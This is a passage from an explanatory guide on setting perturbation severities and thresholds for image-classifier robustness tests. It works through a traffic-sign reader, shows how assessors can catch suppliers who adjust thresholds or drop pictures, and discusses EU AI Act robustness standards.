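None of these five levels matches the supplier's camera, whose noise peaks at σ = 18, below the mildest level. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the levels to range from "negligible to pulverizing", not to match any particular sensor. Their program adds noise of the same strength to every pixel of a finished photograph, then saves the result as a lightly compressed JPEG. In a real camera, the noise depends on brightness and amplification, and the camera's own processing may smooth it before the network receives the picture. The same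 σ also does more damage to a sign 45 pixels wide than to a large object that fills a photograph.

Level numbers mean even less outside the benchmark that defines them. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls its noise levels mild, moderate and strong, and sets them so that the pictures look about as degraded as those with other corruptions. The table converts three sets of levels to a 0 to 255 scale. The conversion assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the noisy-data study and that the picture uses the full brightness range in *RESBev*.

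| Source | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* | 20 | 31 | 46 | 66 | 97 |
| *RESBev* | 26 | 51 | 77 | – | – |
| *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* | 26 | 77 | 128 | – | – |

"Noise at level 3" can thus mean σ = 46 or σ = 128. In *RESBev*, the amount of noise also varies by picture, because it is set as a fraction of each picture's brightness range. A foggy picture with little contrast therefore gets less noise, although fog does not reduce sensor noise.

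Benchmarks also reuse ranges from earlier benchmarks. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) follows an earlier benchmark in drawing its severities from predefined ranges, with a motion blur of 15 to 34 pixels. The supplier's camera would need an exposure of 48 milliseconds to produce 15 pixels of blur at 20 m. The fog in that study has an opacity of 0.4 to 0.8 regardless of distance. An opacity of 0.8 leaves 20% of the contrast. Under the contrast formula in the Japanese driving framework, this corresponds to a visibility of about 37 m for a sign 20 m away, but about 112 m for one 60 m away.

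Researchers disagree on whether the top level of ImageNet-C is too severe. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object. Hu and colleagues found that participants tolerated a wider range of noise than ImageNet-C covers. The disagreement may be due to the different tasks. A supplier should look at its own images before citing either finding.

I would use the field measurements to set the bound, an experiment with people to find where the system should give a warning instead of a reading, and ImageNet-C only to compare candidate networks. For that comparison, the supplier has to know what the developers trained each network on. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports one network's results with and without the noise tests because that network was trained on exactly the benchmark's five noise values. A supplier that buys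 a network may not be told about such an overlap.

### Setting the levels

An upper bound on severity still leaves the levels below it to be chosen, and these can be unevenly spaced. In ImageNet-C, the noise rises by about 10 brightness steps from level 1 to level 2 and by about 31 from level 4 to level 5. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures the resulting distortion with three image-quality metrics and also finds uneven increases between levels. For some corruptions, the measured distortion doesn't even rise regularly with the level.

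A public dataset made for traffic signs has the same problem. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports that the dataset's creators set five levels by looking at the pictures, from no visible effect to small and distant signs being nearly impossible to see. For noise, the settings in their editing program were 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71. These levels are suitable for comparing detectors, but a noise setting of 71 can't be converted into a property of a camera.

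The supplier should write each level as a physical or numerical value, such as σ for noise, pixels at a stated distance for blur, or metres of visibility for fog. It can start with three levels per family, one of them at the bound, and add another between any neighbouring levels whose results differ by more than half the threshold. An extra level below the bound can only reveal more if the supplier judges each family by its worst level, not its average.

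Suppose two engineers at the supplier each write a plan with the same families but different bounds. One uses typical conditions, with σ = 5, a blur of 3 pixels and fog with 200 m visibility. The other wants a safety margin and uses σ = 20, a blur of 9 pixels and fog with 50 m visibility. A sign 20 m away keeps 74% of its contrast in the thinner fog and 30% in the denser fog.

### Metric, threshold and two verdicts

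Both engineers use the performance drop, averaged over the three families. The supplier derives the threshold from what the car maker will accept. The display can fall back on the speed limit in the navigation map, so the car maker tolerates 9% wrong readings in poor conditions. The network already misreads 4% of signs in good conditions, so the threshold is a drop of 5 percentage points. The supplier sets this threshold before the assessment, as the ISO/IEC draft requires.

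Each accuracy in the table is the one at the plan's bound. All the values are invented.

| | Milder plan | Accuracy | Harsher plan | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | σ = 5 | 95.0% | σ = 20 | 90.0% |
| Motion blur at 20 m | 3 pixels | 93.4% | 9 pixels | 84.0% |
| Fog | 200 m visibility | 92.1% | 50 m visibility | 78.0% |
| Mean | | 93.5% | | 84.0% |
| Mean drop from 96% | | 2.5 points | | 12 points |
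| Verdict at 5 points | | Pass | | Fail |

The verdicts are opposite even though the network, families, metric and threshold are identical. A threshold of 5 points is therefore incomplete without the severity at which it applies. Lowering the severity has the same effect as loosening the threshold, but readers are less likely to notice it because both reports give the threshold as "5 points".

The engineers could instead have used the metric from Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, which counts a picture as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every setting in the range. The metric excludes pictures that the classifier mislabels even when they are unaltered. Like the worst-case score in IEEE 3129, it usually gives a lower result than an average.

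The supplier could also count signs instead of pictures. A camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, and Groß and colleagues improved accuracy by combining the outputs for successive pictures. This would probably help more against noise, which changes from picture to picture, than against fog, which affects them all. A plan that counts signs should therefore perturb the whole series of pictures of each sign and keep the fog constant within each series.

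The 2019 results for ImageNet-C also show that measuring performance drops can favour less accurate networks. The benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted pictures, averaging 77% of AlexNet's, but its increase in errors from unaltered to corrupted pictures was larger, averaging 105% of AlexNet's. The car maker's limit of 9% wrong readings avoids this problem.

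### How an average hides a weak family

Using the mean drop does not change the result in either plan above, because every family falls on the same side of the 5-point threshold as the mean. The drops are 1.0, 2.6 and 3.9 points in the milder plan, and 6, 12 and 18 points in the harsher one.

Now suppose the supplier retrains the network on noisy and blurred pictures and repeats the milder plan. Accuracy is 95.5% under noise, 95.0% under blur and 84.5% in fog:

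mean drop = (0.5 + 1.0 + 11.5) / 3 = 4.3 points

The network passes, although it misreads about 15 of every 100 signs in fog, up from 8. With three families, a 5-point limit on the mean loss allows a loss of up to 15 points on one family if there is no loss on the other two. With ten families, the loss on one could reach 50 points.

Real results vary almost as much. ResNet-50 averages 77% on ImageNet-C, with scores ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. A reader who saw only the average would not know the score for frosted glass, which may be the benchmark's closest match to a steamed-up lens.

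The remedy is to set a separate limit for each family and report the mean as additional information. The ISO/IEC draft supports this approach by requiring testers to consider each perturbation separately whenever possible. The limits can differ. If the car maker accepts more errors in fog because drivers slow down, the plan can allow 8 points for fog and 3 for noise, as long as the supplier can show where the numbers come from.

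### Sample size near the threshold

With a separate limit of 5 points, the fog result of 3.9 in the milder plan is close enough for chance to matter. Suppose the test used pictures of 1,000 different signs. Fog turned 47 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers correct, so the net loss was 39 answers. The standard error of the drop is

√(0.055 − 0.039²) / √1,000 = 0.0073, or 0.73 points,

where 0.055 is the share of answers that changed between right and wrong. Hu and colleagues use a one-sided check that the supplier can adapt. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop and compares the sum with the limit:

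3.9 + 1.645 × 0.73 = 5.1 points

The network passes on the measured value but not with 95% confidence. At the same error rates, testing about 1,200 signs would be just enough to reach that confidence, and with 4,000 signs the upper limit would fall to 4.5 points.

Without such a margin, a weak network is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. For example, a network whose true drop in fog is 5.5 points should fail. If fog changes 7% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, it still passes about 39% of tests with 200 signs, 19% with 2,000 and 3% with 10,000. The one-sided check instead encourages larger tests, because a supplier with few signs has to beat the threshold by a wide margin.

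The calculation uses the number of signs, and using the number of pictures instead can make a small test look large. If the 1,000 pictures showed only 100 signs, ten pictures each, and the network tended to read a sign either right every time or wrong every time, the test would provide evidence on little more than 100 cases, and the upper limit could be as high as 7.7 points. In the data of Groß and colleagues, each sign appears in 29 or 30 photographs. Their test set has 11,760 photographs of 392 signs, and 28 weather situations for each sign's series of photographs raise the total to 329,280 pictures. The extra copies help to estimate the effect of the weather but don't increase the number of signs tested.

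### Which records decide between the plans?

The supplier could defend either plan on paper. The ISO/IEC draft requires it to set the threshold in advance and justify its datasets, which both engineers have done. The draft describes added noise as representing perturbations that can "realistically occur" in the system's environment, which fits typical conditions as well as rare ones. An AIC4 report could disclose either set of levels, and the parties to an IEEE 3129 test could agree on either. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the milder plan would take more work, because the supplier would have to explain what happens in fog with visibility below 200 m. Only the Japanese framework contains a figure that would support one plan over the other, the 50 m visibility at which authorities close a road.

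Both plans also have two defects that changing the severities would not fix. Neither tests noise together with blur, which would probably count as a meaningful combination under the ISO/IEC draft, and neither gives a reason for leaving out stickers.

The supplier's own records are a better guide to severity than the documents. The grey-card measurements show noise of up to σ = 18, so σ = 5 is too low a bound and σ = 20 is reasonable. The camera's exposure log shows a maximum of 20 milliseconds, or 6 pixels of blur, so the milder plan is too lenient on blur and the harsher one too severe. The blur test should use 6 pixels, which neither engineer proposed, and its result can't be inferred from the results of the two proposed tests.

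Weather records leave more room for judgement. Suppose visibility is below 200 m for 0.5% of driving time, below 100 m for 0.1% and below 50 m for 0.01%. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, that is 90 minutes, 18 minutes and about 2 minutes. A wrong speed limit on a display does limited harm, so the supplier might choose 100 m and switch to the map in denser fog, if the system can recognise it. If the same network controlled the car's speed, 18 minutes a year below 100 m would be hard to ignore. If the supplier chooses 100 m, the domain statement should say "fog with at least 100 m visibility", because the two engineers interpreted "fog" alone so differently.

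The dated list of test runs could matter more than all the measurements. If the supplier ran the harsher plan in March, saw the drop of 12 points and wrote the milder plan in April, the appeal to typical conditions is much less convincing. If both plans date from before the first perturbed picture, the engineers disagreed honestly.

The entry for fog in the final plan might read:

*Fog: visibility 100 m, sign at 20 m, 55% of contrast left. Basis: hourly readings from 40 weather stations, 2021–2025; visibility was lower for 0.1% of driving time. Denser fog: the display uses the map. Limit: 5 points for fog alone, upper 95% bound, at least 1,500 signs. Decided 4 March 2026. Earlier runs with fog: one, on 11 February 2026, at 200 m, drop 3.9 points.*

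## Checking another party's test plan

An assessor usually receives a test plan and its results together, after the supplier has made every choice. It helps to check the choices in the order the supplier should have made them, because later choices depend on earlier ones. For example, the assessor can't judge a limit on fog before knowing whether the domain of use includes fog.

In this invented example, the car maker receives a finished test plan from a second supplier of traffic-sign readers. The domain of use is the same as the first supplier's and includes night driving, rain and fog. The network reads 96% of 1,500 unaltered signs correctly, and the threshold is a drop of 5 percentage points. The supplier writes that the classifier "is robust to image disturbances" and reports an average drop of 1.4 points.

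| Family | Levels tested | Performance drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | σ = 20, 31, 46 | 0.9, 1.6, 3.4 |
| Motion blur | 2, 4, 6 pixels | 0.3, 1.1, 4.2 |
| Rotation | 5°, 10°, 15° | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 |

### The claim and the choice of families

The assessor can begin by rewriting the claim so that the tests could support it: "Version 2.3 loses less than 5 points of accuracy under noise up to σ = 46, motion blur up to 6 pixels or rotation up to 15°." The supplier should then confirm this wording. If the supplier objects that customers need a broader claim, more tests are needed to support it. The assessor should also request the checksum of the tested network's file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. If it differs from the checksum of the delivered network, the results are for a different product.

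Next, the assessor compares the conditions in the domain description with the families in the plan. Night driving explains the noise and speed explains the blur, but no family represents rain or fog. The plan also includes rotation, though no condition in the domain description justifies it. A bent post may tilt a sign by a few degrees, but the supplier doesn't mention one. Including rotation also lowers the average drop, which would be 1.9 points for noise and blur alone.

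The supplier's risk analysis should explain both the missing perturbation families and the extra one. A plan that lists the same families as an image-editing library, but no road conditions, suggests that the supplier chose the families from what the software offers.

### Where each severity range ends

The three noise levels are the first three of the five in ImageNet-C. The supplier gives no reason for using them or for stopping at the third. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that a tool's default settings can mislead, and expect an audit to include the testers' settings and the reasons for them. The copied levels may still be suitable, but showing that would require measuring the camera's noise.

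A test range may also end just before the network would fail. The network loses another 0.8 points between 2 and 4 pixels of blur, and another 3.1 between 4 and 6. If it lost only 3.1 more between 6 and 8 pixels, the total drop would be 7.3 points. The same calculation for noise gives a drop of about 5.8 points at σ = 66, the fourth level in ImageNet-C. Both ranges therefore end one step before the network would probably fail.

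This pattern alone doesn't prove that the supplier chose the levels to get a pass. If the camera can't produce more than 6 pixels of blur, a collapse at 8 pixels doesn't matter. The assessor should request the measurements behind each bound, the log of all runs (including those outside the final range), and one new run beyond the bound.

The supplier does have a source for the blur, but applied it at the wrong distance. The supplier's log records exposures of up to 20 milliseconds, which justify testing up to 6 pixels of blur for a sign 20 m ahead. But the domain starts at 10 m, where the blur is twice as long relative to the sign. If the network scales every sign to the same size, this is like 12 pixels of blur at 20 m, twice the highest level tested.

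### Pictures whose correct answer has changed

A strong perturbation can change the meaning of an input. Rotating a "straight ahead" arrow 90° clockwise makes it point to the right, and a typing error that turns "not" into "now" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the tester keeps the old label, the results are wrong.

The error can make a network look worse or better than it is. Suppose a tester shifts the photographs of 100 cracked bottle caps sideways, and in 12 of them the crack moves out of the frame. If a network labels these 12 "sound", it is right about what remains in the picture, but the tester counts 12 failures. If it still labels them "cracked", the tester counts 12 correct answers, although the network may have learned to recognise something other than cracks, such as the background of the photographs.

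The assessor should request a random sample of altered pictures from the highest level of each family and have two people label them without seeing the original labels. If they find no wrong label among 100 pictures, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the labels are wrong. Failures that cluster in a few classes, such as arrows, are a reason to look at more pictures from those classes.

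### When the threshold first appeared

The final plan gives the threshold as 5 points, but not the date the supplier chose it. The assessor needs the plan's revision history and the date of every run on altered pictures. The date the supplier created those pictures is also useful, because no trial run was possible before then.

The 2 May revision of the test plan set a threshold of 3 points. According to the records, the first run was on 14 May, and the 20 May revision raised the threshold to 5 points. The network would have missed the earlier threshold for both noise and blur. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the car maker relaxed its own requirement between the two revisions, in which case the supplier can produce the car maker's letter. Without such a letter, the assessor should judge the results against 3 points.

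A less obvious sign is a threshold just above the worst result, such as 4.5 points when the worst drop is 4.2. File dates are weak evidence, because anyone with access can change them. A copy of the plan that the supplier sent to the customer before the first run is much stronger evidence.

### Missing conditions, missing pictures and combinations

A good plan lists the conditions that the supplier considered and rejected, with a reason for each. Without this list, the assessor can't tell whether a missing condition was rejected or overlooked. Complaints and failure reports from earlier products are also worth requesting, because they may describe conditions missing from the plan.

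Test results can also omit pictures. Here, the results for 6 pixels of blur cover only 1,431 of the 1,500 signs, because the supplier removed 69 pictures as "unreadable". The network read 1,314 of those 1,431 correctly, or 91.8%. If the 69 count as errors, accuracy is 87.6% and the drop is 8.4 points instead of 4.2. Removing them is defensible only if the product also rejects such pictures on the road. Comparing the number of results with the number of test pictures takes a minute and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

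The supplier tested no combinations, although night driving causes both noise and blur. The assessor can estimate the combined effect without running more tests if the supplier provides the network's answer for each picture. Suppose noise alone makes the network misread 55 signs it had read correctly, blur alone makes it misread 65, and 20 signs are on both lists. Then 100 signs, or 6.7% of the 1,500, fail under at least one of the two. Most of them would probably fail under both together, which would put the combined drop above 5 points.

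When a plan combines perturbations, the assessor should check the severity levels of the combinations. Two perturbation families at three levels each allow nine combinations, and a supplier that tests only the mildest learns little about how the system performs in harsher conditions, such as on a dark road.

### Reproducing the result

Two competent teams can test the same system and get different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a late 2024 trial in which government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same language model the same school mathematics problems. The American team measured 96.4% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and output logs, and found that their programs extracted answers from the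 model's text differently and set different limits on its length. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%.

The original gap of 6.5 points was larger than the sign reader's threshold. In a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 because the teams had given the model different instructions, which was a choice rather than a mistake. Neither test involved perturbations, but perturbation tests also have settings that change the result, such as whether the program resizes a picture before or after adding noise.

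To repeat the sign reader's test, an assessor needs the code, the software versions, the pictures and the random seed, a number that makes the program generate the same noise again. The network should give almost exactly the same answers when the seed is reused, while new seeds will change some individual answers but should produce a similar drop in accuracy. If the supplier's result is better than all of 19 reruns with new seeds, the supplier may have reported its luckiest run, because a result that wasn't picked for being good would be the best of the 20 only 5% of the time. The assessor can't make this check if the supplier can provide only averages.

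The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also discussed registering experiments before running them. For a perturbation test, this would also establish when the threshold was set.

### The conclusion drawn from the results

Finally, the assessor compares the supplier's summary with the remaining evidence. The claim "robust to image disturbances" covers fog, rain and dirt, which the supplier never tested. The assessor could accept a narrower statement about noise up to σ = 46 if the 5-point threshold stands. The blur result does not support a pass at 6 pixels until the supplier justifies removing the 69 pictures, and even then it would not cover signs closer than 20 m.

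Assessors should treat missing evidence differently from evidence that contradicts the test plan. If there are no camera measurements, the assessor can request them and suspend judgement. If the measurements conflict with the plan, as the exposure log does, the supplier has to change the test or the claim.

Owotogbe and colleagues expect a narrower conclusion when limited time or computing power has reduced testing. A supplier may have had a good reason to test only 200 signs, such as the cost of labelling, but its conclusion should still be limited to what those 200 results support.

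### What practitioners think of such requirements

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published 43 requirements, which are the closest thing to a checklist for robustness audits. They classed 41 as strongly supported, meaning at least 75% of the 128 practitioners surveyed agreed and the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. The table shows the requirements most relevant to a perturbation plan. The remaining respondents were neutral.

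| Requirement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the quality of the test data, including labels | 87.5% | 4.7% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 6.3% |
| Adapt perturbations and thresholds to the field of use | 85.9% | 3.9% |
| Allow testers to configure the tools | 83.6% | 5.5% |
| Use standardised metrics | 82.8% | 10.9% |
| Define the scope, with reasons for exclusions | 81.3% | 4.7% |
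| Stress-test the model under defined conditions | 81.3% | 6.3% |
| Involve experts early, while the team sets acceptance criteria | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Define what the auditor may access | 79.7% | 6.3% |

The requirements address severity only as part of adapting the test to the field of use and configuring the tools. Under tool configuration, the researchers warn about default settings. The results list that requirement only as a statement that tools should be configurable, so the 83.6% may not apply to the warning.

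The practitioners objected mostly to how people might apply the requirements. One asked for a balance between standardisation and flexibility, and another warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". Several wanted clearer thresholds and assumptions. One asked for explicit "out-of-scope" boundaries, which would help with the missing fog test. Another complained about the lack of practical, tool-independent guidance. If a plan gives no reason for its severity levels, an assessor can cite the study to demand one, but the study gives no method for judging that reason.

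The ratings are also weak evidence about which checks matter most. Agreement with each of the 43 requirements was between 72% and 88%, and few people would oppose good data or clear documentation in a survey. Of the 128 respondents, 81% had at most three years of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 reported such work among their activities. The requirements have not yet been tested in real audits.

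### Documents, repeated tests and new tests

An assessor with **documents alone** can establish when the threshold appeared, where each bound came from and whether the claim fits the tests. The two most damaging findings about the second supplier, the earlier threshold and the 69 missing pictures, came from documents. Testing could not have revealed the first, because the network's answers don't show when somebody chose the 5-point threshold. However, documents can't show that the reported results are correct.

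**Repeating the tests** can reveal programming errors, a lucky random draw or the wrong version of the network. A perfect match shows only that the supplier reported its test correctly. The repeated test uses the same perturbation families, levels and images, so it has the same gaps.

**New tests** can fill those gaps, and refuting a claim usually takes fewer of them than confirming one. Suppose the assessor photographs 300 signs, adds fog and measures a drop of 9 points, with 13% of the answers changing from right to wrong or the reverse. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13 points, so the assessor can reject a claimed drop of 4. A measured drop of 4 points on the same 300 signs would not have confirmed that the true drop was below 5.

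An assessor's options depend on their access to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues for black-box access as the minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The paper also describes the results as faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This holds only if the supplier connects the assessor to the version that customers get, which the checksum can also help confirm.

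*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits (2024)* explains what auditors miss when they have only black-box access. White-box access lets them run stronger attacks. Outside-the-box access to the developer's records lets them examine the development process and design better-targeted tests. The two papers are compatible because the other sets only a minimum, and this one explains why auditors need more than that.

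The assessor's report should state which access the supplier refused, because "no weakness found" means much less if the assessor could only read documents.

### Do assessors reach the same verdict?

Nobody knows how often two assessors would agree about the second supplier's plan. Owotogbe and colleagues list agreement between auditors as an open question and propose giving several auditors the same system. Few real audits are available to learn from. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link (2026)*, which reviews audits of whole AI systems, reports that more than 66% of the audits it covers are concepts or proposals and that most lack an external, independent auditor.

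Assessors can disagree when they score the same controls. In a small AI security comparison reported in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source projects on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases and differed by more than one level only once. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. If the pass mark had been 2, the assessors would have reached opposite verdicts on 5 of the 30 controls.

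Scores differed mostly where a document described a practice but no file proved that anyone followed it. Huang and colleagues used the lower score in those cases. By the same rule, an assessor would not accept "levels reflect typical conditions" as a justification until the supplier provides the supporting measurements.

*Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from medicine. Six raters used a standard questionnaire to judge the risk of bias in 42 published studies of models that predict melanoma. For the first 20 studies, the raters had only the published instructions, and their agreement on the overall verdict was 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa, barely better than chance. They agreed most on whether a study had defined and determined its outcome properly, for which medicine has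 established procedures, and much less on its statistical analysis.

The raters then discussed their disagreements and wrote a manual with rules for this kind of study. On the remaining 22 studies, agreement on the overall verdict rose to about 0.48. Assessors of perturbation plans could write and agree on similar rules before they read any results, for instance that a severity bound without a measurement counts as missing.

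An overall verdict is harder to agree on than a single check. In the medical questionnaire, the worst of four partial ratings determined the overall one, much as one serious defect can be enough to fail a test plan. If two assessors agreed on each of eight checks 90% of the time, independently of the other checks, they would agree on all eight only 43% of the time. Their report should therefore give a finding for each check, so that readers can see where they differed.

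Kaiser and colleagues caution that high agreement does not make the ratings correct, because a group can develop its own standard through discussion. For example, two assessors who both accept the ImageNet-C levels out of habit will agree about the second supplier's noise test without asking how much noise the supplier's camera produces.

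## Whether standards should prescribe families and severities

Assessors would have less to disagree about if a standard fixed the perturbation families and severity levels in advance. A new legal duty in the European Union has strengthened the case for this, because providers of high-risk AI systems will have to show that their systems are robust enough and need to know what level of robustness is sufficient.

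### An "appropriate" level of robustness

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness throughout their life cycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It specifies no perturbation families, metrics or pass marks. Lawmakers left benchmarks and measurement methods for the Commission to develop with others.

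Article 15 will apply to the bank's loan model, because judging people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. The bank can't tell from Article 15 whether it has to test only rounded incomes or also monthly salaries entered as annual ones, which change far more decisions. It also can't tell how many changed decisions are too many. The bank carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve its choices before it uses the model.

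The bank has more time than the Act originally gave it. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

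Harmonised standards are meant to make such duties more precise. A European standards body writes each standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but then have to show in another way that they meet those requirements.

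This presumption makes it riskier to leave the choice of perturbations to providers. If a harmonised standard only required them to choose relevant perturbations and give reasons, one bank could test rounded incomes, another could test monthly salaries entered as annual ones, and both could claim the presumption by documenting their choices well.

### European adoption and harmonisation

Providers can easily mistake an adopted standard for a harmonised one. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, November 2025) wrongly calls ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 the "existing harmonised standard" on the robustness of neural networks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in 2023, but they are private associations, and their adoption of an international document doesn't give it legal effect under the Act.

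The document is also a technical report, so it contains no requirements to comply with. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft on quality management under the Act, is a candidate for harmonisation. Its foreword states that the Commission requested the standard and refers to an annex on its relationship with EU law. Even a finished standard of this kind gives no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

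A provider that follows TR 24029-1 therefore gets no presumption of conformity, and the technical report's definition of robustness, performance "under any circumstances", is not the legal meaning of the word in Article 15. Correcting the mistake strengthens the argument in *Lost in Vagueness* that providers lack guidance, because they have even less than the paper suggests.

### What the Commission asked for

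CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's standardisation request, M/593, in May 2023. The request has separate items for accuracy and robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help with the drafting.

As Tamponi and colleagues describe M/593, the Commission wants standards to address risks common to AI systems and, where relevant, to provide specifications for particular domains and uses. These specifications must be concrete and verifiable and include testing procedures. A standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

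This wording requires more than a list of examples but does not require a fixed test. A standard could satisfy it by listing noise, blur and fog for cameras and explaining how to choose among them, without setting severity levels. Providers should also check the current wording of the request. By February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) cited the request as C(2025) 3871, the number of a later Commission decision.

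In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, put more weight on general requirements. It wanted a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, and it expected the general ones to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues think standards can hardly be both general and prescriptive.

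The two aims conflict if a standard fixes the values, because no noise level suits every camera, but they conflict less if it prescribes how to find them. A requirement to measure the noise of every installed camera and test at the highest level measured would apply in both a bottle-cap factory and a hospital, and an assessor could check whether the provider had met it. The Centre's lead author, Josep Soler Garrido, and colleagues have called for similar guidance on setting acceptable thresholds for a system's context and risks.

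The Commission can also use a checklist to reject vague drafts of harmonised standards. Positive answers to every question make acceptance by the Commission more likely, according to ETSI's *Common checklist for ESOs EC HASTAC*. Tamponi and colleagues report that the checklist requires mandatory passages to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A robustness standard that left severity entirely to the provider could have trouble meeting that requirement.

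### The European robustness draft

The European standard on robustness is still at an early stage, and its number has changed. In 2024, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC was working on a single "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* describes it as a set of high-level requirements and an entry point to more detailed standards.

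The committee later moved accuracy and robustness into a second part, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), gives the part's scope as "high-level horizontal requirements" plus guidance and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. This suggests the standard will explain how to choose perturbations more than list them. In February 2026, the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission, before the public enquiry.

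The committee then divided the framework again. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as the part on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for two separate parts, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, the latter planned as DIN EN 18229-5. DIN still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below describes transparency, so the title alone could mislead someone ordering it.

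ETUC notes that projects in progress are confidential, and DIN's entry for Part 5 has no summary. Providers outside the standards bodies therefore cannot yet plan for Part 5's requirements on perturbations, severities or thresholds, although they can ask their national body for information. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part is not specific to any sector. If the committee takes the same approach to robustness, lists of perturbations for medicine or finance will have to come from elsewhere.

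Another draft, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers attacks and went to public enquiry in May 2026. StandICT.eu lists adversarial examples among its topics. The noise test and the attack test for one system could therefore fall under two standards with different rules for severity.

The timetable is tight. CEN and CENELEC originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Commission has since stressed the urgency of the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue". Part 5 began 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply, and in that time the committee has to finish the draft and hold an enquiry, and the Commission has to assess the result. The enquiry on the quality management standard brought 1,288 comments, and the draft failed its first vote, although the standard was published by July 2026.

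### The proposal for domain standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard leaves so much to interpretation that providers can comply superficially. They think that which perturbations matter depends on the use, the data and the model. A system that reads medical scans may have to handle images from a different scanner or radiation dose, while a text system may have to handle changes to characters, words or whole sentences. Design choices also affect a model's weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

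They would keep a general standard for shared terms and principles, and add standards for each domain. Each of these would contain a taxonomy of perturbations, with their causes, the development stage at which they arise and possible remedies. For the loan model, one entry might be "monthly income in the annual field", caused by a badly designed form and remedied by a check against the payslip. A bank that left this error out of its test would have to explain why.

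The standards bodies would also maintain an online repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, along with their limitations. Providers could propose methods and report their experience. It would cover regulatory sandboxes too, in which providers test systems under an authority's supervision.

The proposal addresses families much better than severities. A taxonomy would have exposed the missing fog test in the second sign reader's plan, but it would not have helped anyone choose between the two plans for the first sign reader, which differed only in severity. Tamponi and colleagues leave tests and thresholds to the repository. New contributions there would be informative until the standards bodies made an official update, so a provider could still choose to test with thin fog.

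The paper also calls for an "exhaustive" taxonomy in each domain, but elsewhere says that identifying every possible risk is unrealistic. The second statement is more plausible, so an assessor should not treat a condition as irrelevant just because the taxonomy omits it.

### Two medical imaging systems

Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies to show how much tests can differ within one field. Both studies use neural networks to detect disease in images and measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

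| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue samples | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | Shenzhen Hospital, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Shenzhen Hospital and a US collection |
| Robustness test | Six adversarial attacks at three strengths each | Change from Chinese to US data |
| Measures | AUROC before and after, and share of successful attacks | AUROC before and after |

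The comparison shows that a single test for "medical images" would have missed what at least one of the teams wanted to know. Testing a model on manipulated images under eighteen attack settings does not measure how well it works on patients in another country, so each needs its own test.

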